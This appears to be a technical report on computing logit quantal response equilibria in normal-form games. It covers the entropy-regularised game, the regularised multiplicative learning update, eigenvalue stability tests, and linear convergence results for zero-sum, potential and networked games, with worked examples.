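# Computing logit quantal response equilibria by online learning: convergence in zero-sum, potential and normal-form games

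## What a logit equilibrium is and what counts as computing one

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its simplest model, the normal-form game, has a finite set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. All players act at once. A player may randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which is a probability distribution over that player's actions. A *strategy profile* consists of one mixed strategy for each player. Players randomise independently, so a profile determines the probability of each combination of actions and therefore each player's expected payoff.

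A *Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one, though sometimes only in mixed strategies. In equilibrium, a player never chooses an action whose expected payoff is even slightly lower than another's. People in laboratory experiments sometimes do choose worse actions, though less often than better ones, and they make mistakes that lose a little payoff more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

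McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, turned this pattern into an equilibrium concept. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player responds to expected payoffs with some randomness, and every player's beliefs about the others account for their randomness. Most economists use the version that takes its form of randomness from the logit model of statistics, and this is also the version for which the convergence theory exists.

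### The logit response

Fix the strategies of everyone except one player. That player's *payoff vector* r lists the expected payoff r(a) of each of its actions a. The *logit response* plays action a with probability

σ(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r(b)/τ) over all the player's actions b.

The *temperature* τ > 0 is the weight on randomness. Economists usually write its inverse, λ = 1/τ, and call it precision or rationality. A *logit equilibrium* is a profile in which every player plays the logit response to the others. Each player's strategy depends on payoffs that depend on the other players' strategies, and closed-form solutions are rare, so equilibria usually have to be computed numerically.

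The formula can be derived from noisy perception. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) let a player see each expected payoff with a random error added, scaled by τ, and pick whichever action looks best. If the errors are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 7 each, mutual defection pays 4 each, and a lone defector gets 12 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always pays 4 or 5 more, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In the logit equilibrium, each player cooperates roughly one time in six at τ = 2.5 and almost never at τ = 0.25.

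Temperature has the same units as payoff, so multiplying every payoff and τ by ten leaves the logit equilibria unchanged. Bland and Turocy (2024) prove a slightly more general form of this result in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*. A temperature is therefore high only relative to the size of the payoffs.

### Why logit play is the same as maximising payoff plus entropy

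Most of the convergence theory rests on a second route to the same formula. It needs two quantities.

The *Shannon entropy* of a mixed strategy π is H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a). It is 0 when π puts all its probability on one action and reaches its maximum, log m, when π is uniform over all m actions. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between two strategies, KL(π ‖ σ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/σ(a)), measures how much π differs from σ. It is never negative and is zero only when π and σ are equal. Swapping π and σ generally changes its value.

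Now add to each player's payoff τ times the entropy of that player's own strategy. The result is the *regularised game*. A player facing payoff vector r wants to maximise Σ π(a) r(a) + τH(π). Taking logarithms in the definition of σ gives r(a) = τ log σ(a) + τ log Z, and substituting this for r(a) gives

Σ π(a) r(a) + τH(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ σ).

The first term on the right depends only on what the others do, so the player cannot affect it. The second term has its maximum, zero, exactly when π = σ. So the logit response is the unique best response in the regularised game, and the logit equilibria of a game are exactly the Nash equilibria of its regularised version.

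By the same identity, a player who uses π instead of σ loses exactly τ KL(π ‖ σ) in regularised payoff. Cen, Chen and Chi (2022) use this step in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* to control how far players are from equilibrium. The entropy term need not mean that people enjoy randomising, though Bland and Turocy mention that interpretation. It matters for computation because it makes each player's problem strictly concave. A player's best response then changes smoothly with an opponent's strategy, whereas in the original game a slight shift in that strategy can make the best response jump from one action to another.

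The two games stay close to each other. Call the most any player could gain by deviating alone the *Nash gap* when the original payoffs are used, and the *QRE-gap* when the regularised ones are. If a player switches from π to π′, the gain in original payoff equals the gain in regularised payoff plus τH(π) − τH(π′). Entropy lies between 0 and log m, so, as Cen and colleagues (2022) show,

Nash gap ≤ QRE-gap + τ log m,

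where m is the largest number of actions any player has. An exact logit equilibrium has a QRE-gap of zero, and therefore no player in it could gain more than τ log m in the original game. With a thousand actions and τ = 0.01 that comes to about 0.07. The logarithm is what makes the bound useful for finding approximate Nash equilibria in games with many actions.

### Existence, and the two ends of the temperature scale

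A logit equilibrium always exists. The map from a strategy profile to the players' logit responses is continuous, and it sends the set of profiles, which is closed, bounded and convex, into itself. By Brouwer's theorem it therefore has a fixed point, which is a logit equilibrium.

A game has only one logit equilibrium when the temperature τ is high enough. As τ grows, the exponents shrink towards zero and every player's response approaches uniform play, whatever the others do. Bland and Turocy add that in this range the logit map is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two profiles closer together, so applying it repeatedly leads to the equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, have a unique logit equilibrium at every positive temperature. Outside these cases, there can be several. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the number is odd in generic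 games, that is, in all games except those with some exact coincidence in their payoffs.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that if τ falls to zero along a sequence of logit equilibria and the profiles converge, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. However, some Nash equilibria are not limits of any such sequence. In a game where both players get 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise, (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone still gets nothing. But at any positive temperature, each player chooses A with some positive probability, which gives A the higher expected payoff for the other player. Both players therefore choose A more than half the time in every logit equilibrium, so no sequence of these equilibria approaches (B, B).

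McKelvey and Palfrey used logit equilibria to select one Nash equilibrium. They follow the connected curve of logit equilibria that starts at uniform play, where τ is infinite. They call this curve the *principal branch*, and in generic games it leads to a single Nash equilibrium.

### A coordination game with one equilibrium or three

Suppose two players each choose between two actions, and each gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. The game has three Nash equilibria: both play the first action, both play the second, or each tosses a fair coin to choose.

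Let the second player choose the first action with probability q. The first player's payoff vector is (q, 1 − q), and the gap between its entries is y = 2q − 1. Let x be the difference between the first player's own two probabilities. Working through the logit formula gives x = tanh(y/2τ), and by symmetry y = tanh(x/2τ). The two differences must be equal: if x were larger than y, the second equation would make y larger than tanh(y/2τ), which is x. So every logit equilibrium of this game is symmetric and solves

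x = tanh(x/2τ).

The right-hand side passes through the origin with slope 1/(2τ) and then flattens out. If τ ≥ 1/2, this slope is at most 1, so the curve meets the line only at x = 0 and uniform play is the only equilibrium. If τ < 1/2, the curve starts out steeper than the line and also crosses it once on each side of the origin.

| τ | Probability on the first action, at each equilibrium | Nash gap of the outer two | Bound τ log 2 |
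|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 | none exist | 0.35 or more |
| 0.4 | 0.86, 0.50, 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.98, 0.50, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999, 0.50, below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.07 |

The last two columns show how loose the entropy bound can be. The bound must hold for every game with that number of actions, and this game is far from the worst case.

The matching game is unusually symmetric, and Bland and Turocy single out pure coordination as a non-generic case. Uniform play is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so it is also a logit equilibrium at every temperature. A path that follows the curve down from high temperature can therefore stay at uniform play all the way to τ = 0.

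Goeree and colleagues study a more typical coordination game. Two players choose high or low effort, the benefit depends on the lower of the two efforts, and high effort costs 0.4 more. If the other player chooses high effort with probability p, the expected payoff from high effort is p − 0.4 higher than from low effort. At low temperature there are again three logit equilibria. Goeree and colleagues argue that the middle one is unstable because noisy responses move play away from it, raising effort if play starts slightly above it and lowering effort if play starts slightly below.

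With these payoffs, high effort pays 0.1 more at p = 1/2, so the response to uniform play lies above one half. As the temperature rises, the low-effort equilibrium merges with the middle one and disappears at τ of about 0.145. Only an equilibrium above one half remains. They write instead that the high-effort equilibrium may vanish, leaving a single equilibrium below one half. That description fits the three-player version, where high effort pays p² − 0.4 more, a negative amount at p = 1/2.

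This agrees with a result in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) for games with two players and two actions each. Under a monotonicity condition, the principal branch ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against an opponent who plays both actions with equal probability.

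### What counts as success

An iterative method produces a sequence of profiles, and a theorem about it has to specify which profile the result applies to, how the error is measured, and how fast the error falls. Results that look alike often differ in one of these respects.

The QRE-gap can be computed from current play without knowing the equilibrium. By the identity above, it equals τ times the largest KL divergence between any player's strategy and that player's logit response. Each player needs only its payoff vector and its own strategy to compute its divergence. The alternative measure is the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current profile, summed over players, which makes most sense when the equilibrium is unique.

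A small QRE-gap doesn't guarantee that the players' strategies are close to an equilibrium. In the matching game at τ = 1/2, suppose both players choose the first action with probability 0.6. The only equilibrium is at 0.5, yet the QRE-gap is about two millionths, because the logit response to 0.6 is roughly 0.599. Near the threshold, the players have almost no incentive to move even when they are some distance from equilibrium. Theorists working on two-player zero-sum games also report the *duality gap*, the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy.

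A convergence theorem may concern the *last iterate*, which is the players' strategies at the final step, or the *average iterate*, which is the mean of their strategies over all steps. In zero-sum games, some classical methods cycle forever while their averages converge. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, give a practical reason for wanting the last iterate to converge, which is that averaging past strategies is infeasible when each one is a large machine-learning model. The main theorem of Cen and colleagues (2022) gives a weaker kind of guarantee, a bound on the average of the QRE-gaps along the run. This implies that at least one profile visited has a gap no larger than that average, but not that the last profile or the averaged strategies do.

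As for speed, an *asymptotic* result promises convergence in the limit and nothing about any particular step. A *finite-time bound* limits the error after any given number of iterations, with explicit constants. The best finite-time bounds in this area have a *linear rate*, which means that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every iteration. For two-player zero-sum games, Cen and colleagues (2021) prove that after t iterations

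KL(equilibrium ‖ current profile) ≤ (1 − ητ)^t × KL(equilibrium ‖ starting profile),

where η is the *learning rate*, the size of one step. With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.01 the factor is 0.999, so the bound falls tenfold about every 2,300 iterations.

The number of iterations needed to reach error ε therefore grows with log(1/ε), whereas many other finite-time bounds grow with a power of 1/ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles log(1/ε) but multiplies 1/ε² by ten thousand.

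Linear convergence means that the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, not that running time grows in proportion to the size of the game. An iteration count doesn't measure the computation within each iteration, and computing expected payoffs from a full table requires going through every combination of actions. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion combinations. As the temperature τ falls, the factor 1 − ητ approaches 1, so each iteration reduces the error by less.

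### Central solvers and learning players

The established way to compute logit equilibria is to trace the curve. A single program holds the whole payoff table, starts from uniform play at λ = 0, and follows the principal branch as λ rises and τ falls. Gambit, a software package for game theory, uses the usual technique, which alternates two steps. The *predictor* computes the curve's direction and takes a step that way. The *corrector* then applies Newton's method to the equilibrium equations to return to the curve. The curve can double back, so that λ temporarily falls, so Bland and Turocy measure progress by distance along the curve. The program stops when the point is close enough to a Nash equilibrium, which Gambit judges by the most any player could still gain by changing strategy, as a fraction of the game's payoff range.

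The direction of the curve depends on how every action's expected payoff changes with every other player's probabilities, and according to Bland and Turocy, computing payoffs takes up the vast majority of the running time. With two players these derivatives are constants, and the method can handle large problems. For example, a two-bidder auction with 50 types of bidder and 100 possible bids takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary machine. With more players, the amount of computation grows quickly. In games that unfold over several moves, a complete plan fixes a choice for every decision point the player might face, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decision points. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, avoids listing the plans by describing strategies through sequences of moves, whose number grows only linearly with the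 number of decision points, and then traces a logit path in that description.

Computing logit equilibria at low temperatures is hard in the worst case. The principal branch ends at a Nash equilibrium, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it. By the Nash-gap bound, a fast method for computing logit equilibria at every temperature in every game would also find approximate Nash equilibria fast. Any theorem that guarantees fast computation therefore has to assume something about the game or exclude low temperatures.

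*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes planning, where the model of the game is known and the task is to compute a solution, from learning, where the model is unknown and the players approximate a solution from interaction. The theory of logit learning mostly falls between the two. In the zero-sum setting of Cen and colleagues (2021), each player receives its exact payoff vector at every step but never sees the payoff matrix or the opponent's actions. It then adjusts its strategy with a simple multiplicative rule, the regularised update, without any coordinator and without computing derivatives of the other player's payoffs.

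Convergence is no longer automatic, however. Bland and Turocy note that iterating towards a logit equilibrium works when λ is small enough but is not guaranteed to work in general. Stability also matters. Newton's method converges to the middle equilibrium of a coordination game as readily as to the outer ones, but players who start near the middle equilibrium and adjust step by step may move away from it.

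## The learning rule and when its fixed points attract

Suppose that all the players of a game adjust their strategies at the same moment, round after round, and that each sees only its own payoff vector r before adjusting. Most of the convergence theory for logit equilibria concerns one rule for doing this, the *regularised update*:

new π(a) ∝ π(a)^(1−ητ) × exp(η r(a)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the player computes the right-hand side for each of its actions and divides by the total. The power 1 − ητ makes the old probabilities more equal, and the exponential then shifts probability towards the actions with higher current payoffs.

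### From policy gradients to a multiplicative rule

In reinforcement learning, a *policy gradient* method moves the parameters of a strategy in the direction that raises expected payoff fastest. Usually each action has one unrestricted parameter θ(a), and the softmax formula π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)) turns these parameters into probabilities. Raising θ(a) raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b).

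Now let the payoff include the entropy term, and write g(a) = r(a) − τ log π(a). The chain rule gives the slope that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, use for each parameter:

slope in θ(a) = π(a) × (g(a) − average of g under π).

Because of the factor π(a), an action with probability near zero has a slope near zero, however high its payoff. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) reports that, for this reason, plain gradient ascent on softmax parameters can take exponentially long in decision problems with many states.

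The *natural* policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2002, measures the size of a step by how much the strategy changes rather than by how much the parameters change. To do so, it multiplies the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for a softmax strategy is

F = Diag(π) − ππᵀ.

Its diagonal entries are π(a)(1 − π(a)) and the others are −π(a)π(b). Multiplying F by the vector g produces exactly the slopes above, so the gradient equals Fg. The pseudo-inverse then undoes F and recovers g, up to a constant added to every entry. Such a constant has no effect on a softmax strategy. One step of size η is therefore

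new θ(a) = θ(a) + η(r(a) − τ log π(a)) + constant.

Since log π(a) is θ(a) minus a constant, the right-hand side equals (1 − ητ)θ(a) + η r(a) plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the regularised update, without the troublesome factor π(a).

### The same step as mirror ascent

The update also solves a small optimisation problem. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, let each player choose the new strategy p that maximises

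Σ p(a) r(a) + τH(p) − β KL(p ‖ π), with β = 1/η − τ.

The last term penalises the player for moving far from its old strategy π. Optimisers call a step of this kind *mirror ascent*. At the maximum, r(a) − τ log p(a) − β(log p(a) − log π(a)) must have the same value for every action, which gives

log p(a) = (r(a) + β log π(a)) / (τ + β) + constant.

Because τ + β = 1/η and β/(τ + β) = 1 − ητ, this is the regularised update again. Ota and colleagues point out that if the two strategies in the KL term are swapped, giving KL(π ‖ p), the problem has no elementary closed-form solution.

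The equivalence changes the step size. Papers on mirror ascent usually call 1/β the step size, and Cen and Chi give the conversion as η/(1 − ητ). At τ = 1, a learning rate of 0.5 in this report's terms is a mirror-ascent step of 1, so a bound on one does not apply directly to the other.

### Multiplicative weights with a fading memory

A player can run the same rule by keeping a score Q(a) for each action. After every round it sets

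new Q(a) = (1 − ητ)Q(a) + r(a),

and it plays each action with probability proportional to exp(ηQ(a)). Game theorists have used this score rule to model human learning. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) obtains it as a special case of experience-weighted attraction, a model by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho, though with payoffs against the actions that opponents actually took instead of expected payoffs. That literature works with a rate of memory loss, here ητ, and an "intensity of choice", here η. The temperature is the ratio of the two.

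A payoff that is k rounds old enters the score with weight (1 − ητ)^k. With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, it loses half its weight in about 14 rounds. If the payoffs stayed constant, the score would converge to r(a)/(ητ) and the strategy to the logit response. Without this decay, the differences between scores would keep growing, and the player would end up playing its best action almost all the time.

That is what happens at τ = 0, where the rule becomes *multiplicative weights*, also known as Hedge: new π(a) ∝ π(a) exp(η r(a)). At the other extreme, ητ = 1, the old strategy drops out and every player simply plays its logit response σ to the previous round. Between the two, as Cen and colleagues observed in their work on potential games, the update is a multiplicative mix. Writing s = ητ,

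new π(a) ∝ π(a)^(1−s) × σ(a)^s.

Against opponents whose strategies are fixed, the logarithm of the ratio between any two probabilities moves a fraction s of the way to its target at each step, so it reaches the target in one step when s = 1. When opponents are also learning, the target moves, and a smaller step can be better. Ota and colleagues compared these cases by training neural networks through self-play on five board games. Removing the entropy term (τ = 0) made the results markedly worse in all five games. Removing the KL penalty (ητ = 1) also hurt, for example in 9×9 Go. These agents estimate their payoffs and take turns to move, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about the exact rule.

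### Fixed points, and two steps by hand

Suppose the update leaves a strategy unchanged and the strategy gives every action positive probability. Dividing both sides of the update by π(a)^(1−ητ) gives π(a)^(ητ) ∝ exp(η r(a)), and raising this to the power 1/(ητ) gives π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/τ). So the fixed points with full support are exactly the logit equilibria, whatever the learning rate.

The restriction to full support matters because, for ητ below 1, an action with probability zero keeps probability zero, so every profile of pure strategies is also a fixed point. Players who start with all probabilities positive never reach or converge to one of these profiles. When an action's probability is tiny, the power 1 − ητ shrinks the logarithm of its odds towards zero, which raises that probability.

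With two actions, a player only needs the log-odds z = log(p/(1 − p)) of its first action, and the update becomes

new z = (1 − ητ)z + η × (payoff of first action − payoff of second action).

In the matching game from the previous section, the payoff difference is 2q − 1 for the first player and 2p − 1 for the second. In this example, τ = 0.4, η = 1, and the players start at p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, so their log-odds are 0.847 and 0.405.

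In the first step, the first player's log-odds become 0.6 × 0.847 + 0.2 = 0.708, so p falls to 0.670. The second player's log-odds become 0.6 × 0.405 + 0.4 = 0.643, so q rises to 0.656. In the second step, the first player's log-odds become 0.6 × 0.708 + 0.311 = 0.736 and the second player's become 0.6 × 0.643 + 0.340 = 0.726, so p is 0.676 and q is 0.674.

The difference between the players' log-odds has fallen from 0.44 to 0.07 to 0.01. Both players are now moving slowly towards the logit equilibrium at 0.86 and away from the one at 0.5, which was closer to where they started.

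### Two neighbours with the same rest points

As η shrinks with τ fixed, the regularised update approaches a continuous flow called *smooth Q-learning*, in which log π(a) changes at the rate r(a) − τ log π(a) minus the average of that quantity over the player's actions. The name comes from Q-learning, which revises the value of one action at a time from sampled rewards. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe the flow as combining a pull towards actions that do better than average with a loss of memory that pulls towards uniform play. Its interior rest points are the logit equilibria. Unlike the update, the flow has no step size, so it cannot overshoot.

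In *stochastic fictitious play*, which Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps studied in 1993, each player forms a belief about its opponents from the frequencies of their past actions and plays the logit response to that belief. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved in 2002 that it converges in several classes of games, including zero-sum and potential games, and *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) gives a guarantee for zero-sum games on networks. Beliefs move by averaging probabilities, not logarithms:

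new x = (1 − w)x + w × logit response to x,

where the weight w in the classical version falls as 1/t. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, study this rule with a constant weight.

The two kinds of averaging can differ greatly away from a fixed point. Suppose one of two actions has probability 0.001, the logit response is 50:50, and the weight on the response is 0.1. Averaging probabilities raises the action's probability to about 0.051 in one step, whereas the regularised update raises it to only 0.002. Both rules have the same fixed points, which are equally stable locally under either rule, as the next calculation shows.

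### The eigenvalue test

Whether play near an equilibrium returns to it depends on what happens to small displacements. Let z(a) = log π(a) for each action of each player. In these coordinates the update is

new z = (1 − s)z + s × r/τ,

up to a constant for each player, and r/τ is the logit response written in the same coordinates. Let J be the Jacobian of the logit response at the equilibrium, meaning the matrix of its partial derivatives. Then one step of the update multiplies a small displacement by

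(1 − s)I + sJ,

where I is the identity matrix.

An eigenvalue μ of J is a number by which J stretches displacements in some particular direction. A complex eigenvalue stands for a rotation combined with stretching. The matching eigenvalue of the update is 1 + s(μ − 1), and displacements die out if all of these have absolute value below 1. Squaring the absolute value gives

1 − 2s(1 − Re μ) + s²|1 − μ|²,

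where Re μ is the real part of μ. For small s the middle term dominates. So if every eigenvalue of J has real part below 1, the update converges locally whenever s is smaller than 2(1 − Re μ)/|1 − μ|² for each of them. If some eigenvalue has real part above 1, the expression exceeds 1 for every positive s, and no learning rate makes the equilibrium attract.

In the matching game at τ = 0.4, J has eigenvalues 1.25 and −1.25 at uniform play. With s = 0.4, the corresponding eigenvalues of the update are 1.1 and 0.1, so at each step a displacement that the players share grows by 10% and a disagreement between them shrinks to a tenth of its size. The two steps computed by hand showed roughly this behavior. At the equilibrium near 0.86, the larger eigenvalue of J is 0.62, so errors shrink by about 15% per step. The test thus confirms Goeree and colleagues' informal argument about the middle equilibrium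 of a coordination game.

In general, J follows from the chain rule. A small change in a player's log-probabilities changes its strategy through the matrix Σ = Diag(π) − ππᵀ, the Fisher information matrix above. The change in strategies alters the other players' payoff vectors through a matrix R of payoff derivatives, and dividing by τ gives J = RΣ/τ. For the probability-averaging rule, the corresponding matrix is ΣR/τ. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as J, so the same test applies to both rules, with w in place of s.

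### Zero-sum games: rotation

In a two-player zero-sum game, if an opponent's switch from b′ to b raises a player's payoff advantage of a over a′ by some amount, then the player's switch from a′ to a lowers the opponent's payoff advantage of b over b′ by the same amount, because the two players' payoffs are opposites. J is therefore antisymmetric in the coordinates Σ^(1/2)z. Changing to these coordinates leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and the eigenvalues of a real antisymmetric matrix are purely imaginary.

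Their real parts are zero, so at any positive temperature the logit equilibrium attracts if the learning rate is small enough. Let A be the payoff matrix, P and Q the two players' Σ matrices at the equilibrium, and ‖B‖ the largest singular value of B = P^(1/2)AQ^(1/2), which measures how strongly the players' choices affect each other. The eigenvalues of J reach as far as ±i‖B‖/τ, and the test becomes

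η < 2τ / (τ² + ‖B‖²).

This is also the local convergence theorem of Ota and colleagues, who prove that if τ(τ + 2β) > ‖B‖², the update converges at a linear rate from every starting point near the equilibrium. In zero-sum games their condition is almost necessary, since the equilibrium repels when the inequality is reversed. They also give a condition that players can check without knowing the equilibrium. It requires τ(τ + 2β) to exceed a quarter of the square of A's largest singular value, which suffices because ‖B‖ is at most half that singular value.

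Ota and colleagues tried many parameter settings on matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 if two coins match and the other wins 1 if they differ. Here ‖B‖ = 1. With β = 1, play converged at τ = 0.5 (learning rate 0.67) and cycled at τ = 0.3 (learning rate 0.77). The boundary between convergence and cycling agreed with the theorem. The formula gives the following values for this game.

| τ | Learning rates that converge locally | Steps to cut a small error tenfold, at the best rate |
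|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1.00 | about 7 |
| 0.5 | below 0.80 | about 21 |
| 0.3 | below 0.55 | about 53 |
| 0.1 | below 0.20 | about 460 |

At low temperature the admissible learning rate is proportional to τ, and the number of steps grows as 1/τ². At τ = 0 no learning rate is small enough. For Hedge in rock-paper-scissors, *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) calculates eigenvalues of the form 1 ± iv, whose absolute value always exceeds 1. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 and η = 0.1, v is about 0.058, and a small distance from equilibrium doubles in about 420 rounds. At the same learning rate, a temperature of 0.017 is enough to make play spiral in towards equilibrium.

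### Potential games: pushes without rotation

In a potential game, when any player changes its own action, its gain equals the change in a single function Φ. Both cross-effects then equal the same difference in Φ, instead of being opposite. J is therefore symmetric in the coordinates used above, so its eigenvalues are real. Play near an equilibrium moves towards it or away from it without spiralling.

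Cen and colleagues define the regularised potential as Φ plus τ times the sum of all players' entropies. The largest eigenvalue is below 1 exactly when this function curves downwards in every direction at the equilibrium. Learning with small steps therefore settles at the function's local maxima and moves away from the saddles between them, such as uniform play in the matching game at low temperature.

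Large steps can prevent convergence even at a peak. Suppose ten commuters choose between two roads, and each loses 0.1 for every other commuter on the same road. At τ = 0.1, uniform play has an eigenvalue of −4.5 for the direction in which all ten lean towards the same road, and its other eigenvalues are 0.5. The equilibrium attracts only if the step size s is below 2/5.5, or about 0.36. With a larger step, the commuters all shift away from the busier road at once, by so much that the other road becomes even busier than the first one was.

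Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (*Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, 2022) studied a continuum of agents who choose between two resources using a forgetting rule of this kind. They proved that for any rate of forgetting, a large enough intensity of choice destabilises the system, and play can then settle into cycles or become chaotic.

### Other games, and the effect of high temperature

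When players' interests are neither opposed nor aligned, the eigenvalues of J can be complex with real parts of either sign, as in Shapley's three-by-three game. In every game, a player's payoff vector doesn't depend on its own strategy, so the diagonal blocks of J are zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. If any eigenvalue has a nonzero real part, at least one must therefore have a positive real part.

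As τ falls, the eigenvalues near a Nash equilibrium in which every action has positive probability grow like 1/τ, so any positive real part eventually exceeds 1. Only equilibria with purely imaginary eigenvalues avoid this. So and Ma require the eigenvalues to be purely imaginary for every way of smoothing the best response, not only entropy, and call equilibria that meet this stronger condition *uniformly stable*. They prove that if an equilibrium fails the stronger condition, some form of smoothing, when weak enough, makes the averaging rule unstable near that equilibrium at every step size. If the condition holds throughout a neighbourhood of a game's only Nash equilibrium, the rule can converge locally under every form of smoothing, with a step size proportional to τ² when τ is small.

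Ota and colleagues extend their theorem to two-player games with arbitrary payoffs. Let B₁ and B₂ be the counterparts of B for the two players' own payoff matrices. Learning converges locally if the matrix with diagonal blocks βI and off-diagonal blocks B₁ and B₂ has norm below τ + β. Here the norm condition is stricter than the eigenvalue condition. Suppose the first player's payoffs depend on the second player's action, but the second player's payoffs don't depend on the first's. The second player then converges on its own and the first follows, so learning converges at any s up to 1. But if the first player's payoffs depend strongly enough on the second's action, the norm condition fails at every learning rate.

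They describe the case of three or more players as challenging because the payoffs no longer fit in a matrix. But stability near an equilibrium depends on the payoffs only through their first derivatives, which fit in a matrix for any number of players. The eigenvalue test applies unchanged to this matrix, which So and Ma compute.

These distinctions don't matter when the temperature τ is high enough. For any vector v of length 1, vᵀΣv is the variance of v(a) when the player draws a from its strategy. This variance is at most 1/2, a value it can reach when the player puts half its probability on each of two actions. Every eigenvalue of J therefore has absolute value at most ‖R‖/(2τ), where ‖R‖ is the largest singular value of R. If τ exceeds ‖R‖/2, this bound is below 1, and the update converges locally for every s up to 1, in any game.

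Wang (2026) points out in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* that earlier arguments bounded Σ by 1 instead of 1/2 and so required twice the temperature. Wang considers games in which each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve one other player. In these games R is the same at every profile, so any τ above ‖R‖/2 guarantees the contraction and the unique equilibrium that Bland and Turocy describe. The constant 1/2 cannot be improved, because uniform play becomes unstable exactly when τ falls below 1/2 in Wang's two-action example, which has ‖R‖ = 1 and the same equilibrium equation as the matching game.

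## Zero-sum games: convergence at a linear rate

The eigenvalue test only describes play close to an equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, suitable learning rules converge to the logit equilibrium at a linear rate with explicit constants, from any starting strategies that give every action positive probability and at any positive temperature. Almost all proofs of these results use the same short calculation.

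### The cancellation identity

Take two strategy profiles, π and π′, in which every action has positive probability. As before, let g(a) = r(a) − τ log π(a) be a player's payoff for an action with the entropy term included, and let g′(a) be the same quantity at π′. Now multiply the difference in strategies by the difference in g, action by action, and add up over both players:

Σ (π(a) − π′(a)) × (g(a) − g′(a)).

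Let A be the first player's payoff matrix, and let x and y be the changes in the two players' strategies. The first player's payoff vector changes by Ay, which contributes xᵀAy to the sum. The second player's payoff vector changes by −Aᵀx, which contributes −xᵀAy. These two terms cancel whatever A is, and only the logarithms remain:

Σ (π(a) − π′(a)) × (g(a) − g′(a)) = −τ [KL(π ‖ π′) + KL(π′ ‖ π)].

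The bracket is the symmetrised KL divergence, summed over players. Optimisation researchers call this property strong monotonicity. It fails in a coordination game, where both players have the same payoff matrix, so the two contributions add up to 2xᵀAy instead of cancelling.

It follows that the equilibrium is unique. At a logit equilibrium, g has the same value for all of a player's actions. Since the differences π(a) − π′(a) sum to zero for each player, the left-hand side is zero when π and π′ are both equilibria. Both KL divergences are then zero, so π = π′.

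### The rate in continuous time

In the smooth Q-learning flow, log π(a) changes at the rate g(a) minus the player's average of g. Let π* be the equilibrium and let D be KL(π* ‖ π), summed over players. Differentiating gives

dD/dt = Σ (π(a) − π*(a)) × g(a).

Since g is constant across actions at the equilibrium, subtracting its equilibrium value changes nothing, and the identity applies:

dD/dt = −τ [KL(π* ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π*)] ≤ −τD.

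So D(t) ≤ exp(−τt) D(0). At τ = 0.01 the bound halves every 69 units of time. Near the equilibrium the two divergences are nearly equal, so D decays at about twice the rate of the bound.

When τ = 0, the right-hand side is zero. If the game has a Nash equilibrium that uses every action, D stays constant and play circles that equilibrium forever. Panayotis Mertikopoulos and colleagues established this recurrence in 2018, and Cen and Chi describe it as the reason multiplicative weights must be modified for its last iterate to converge.

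### Networks of players

Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, proved the continuous-time result for any number of players. They study *polymatrix* games, in which each player occupies a node of a network, plays a two-player matrix game with every neighbour, uses the same strategy in all of them and receives the sum of the payoffs. The game is *weighted zero-sum* if some set of positive weights w makes the weighted total of the players' payoffs zero for every combination of actions. Each player k may have its own temperature T_k. Their theorem gives

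d/dt Σ w_k KL(p_k ‖ x_k) = −Σ w_k T_k [KL(p_k ‖ x_k) + KL(x_k ‖ p_k)],

where x is current play and p is the logit equilibrium. If all the temperatures are positive, the equilibrium is unique and the weighted distance to it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−T_min t), where T_min is the lowest temperature.

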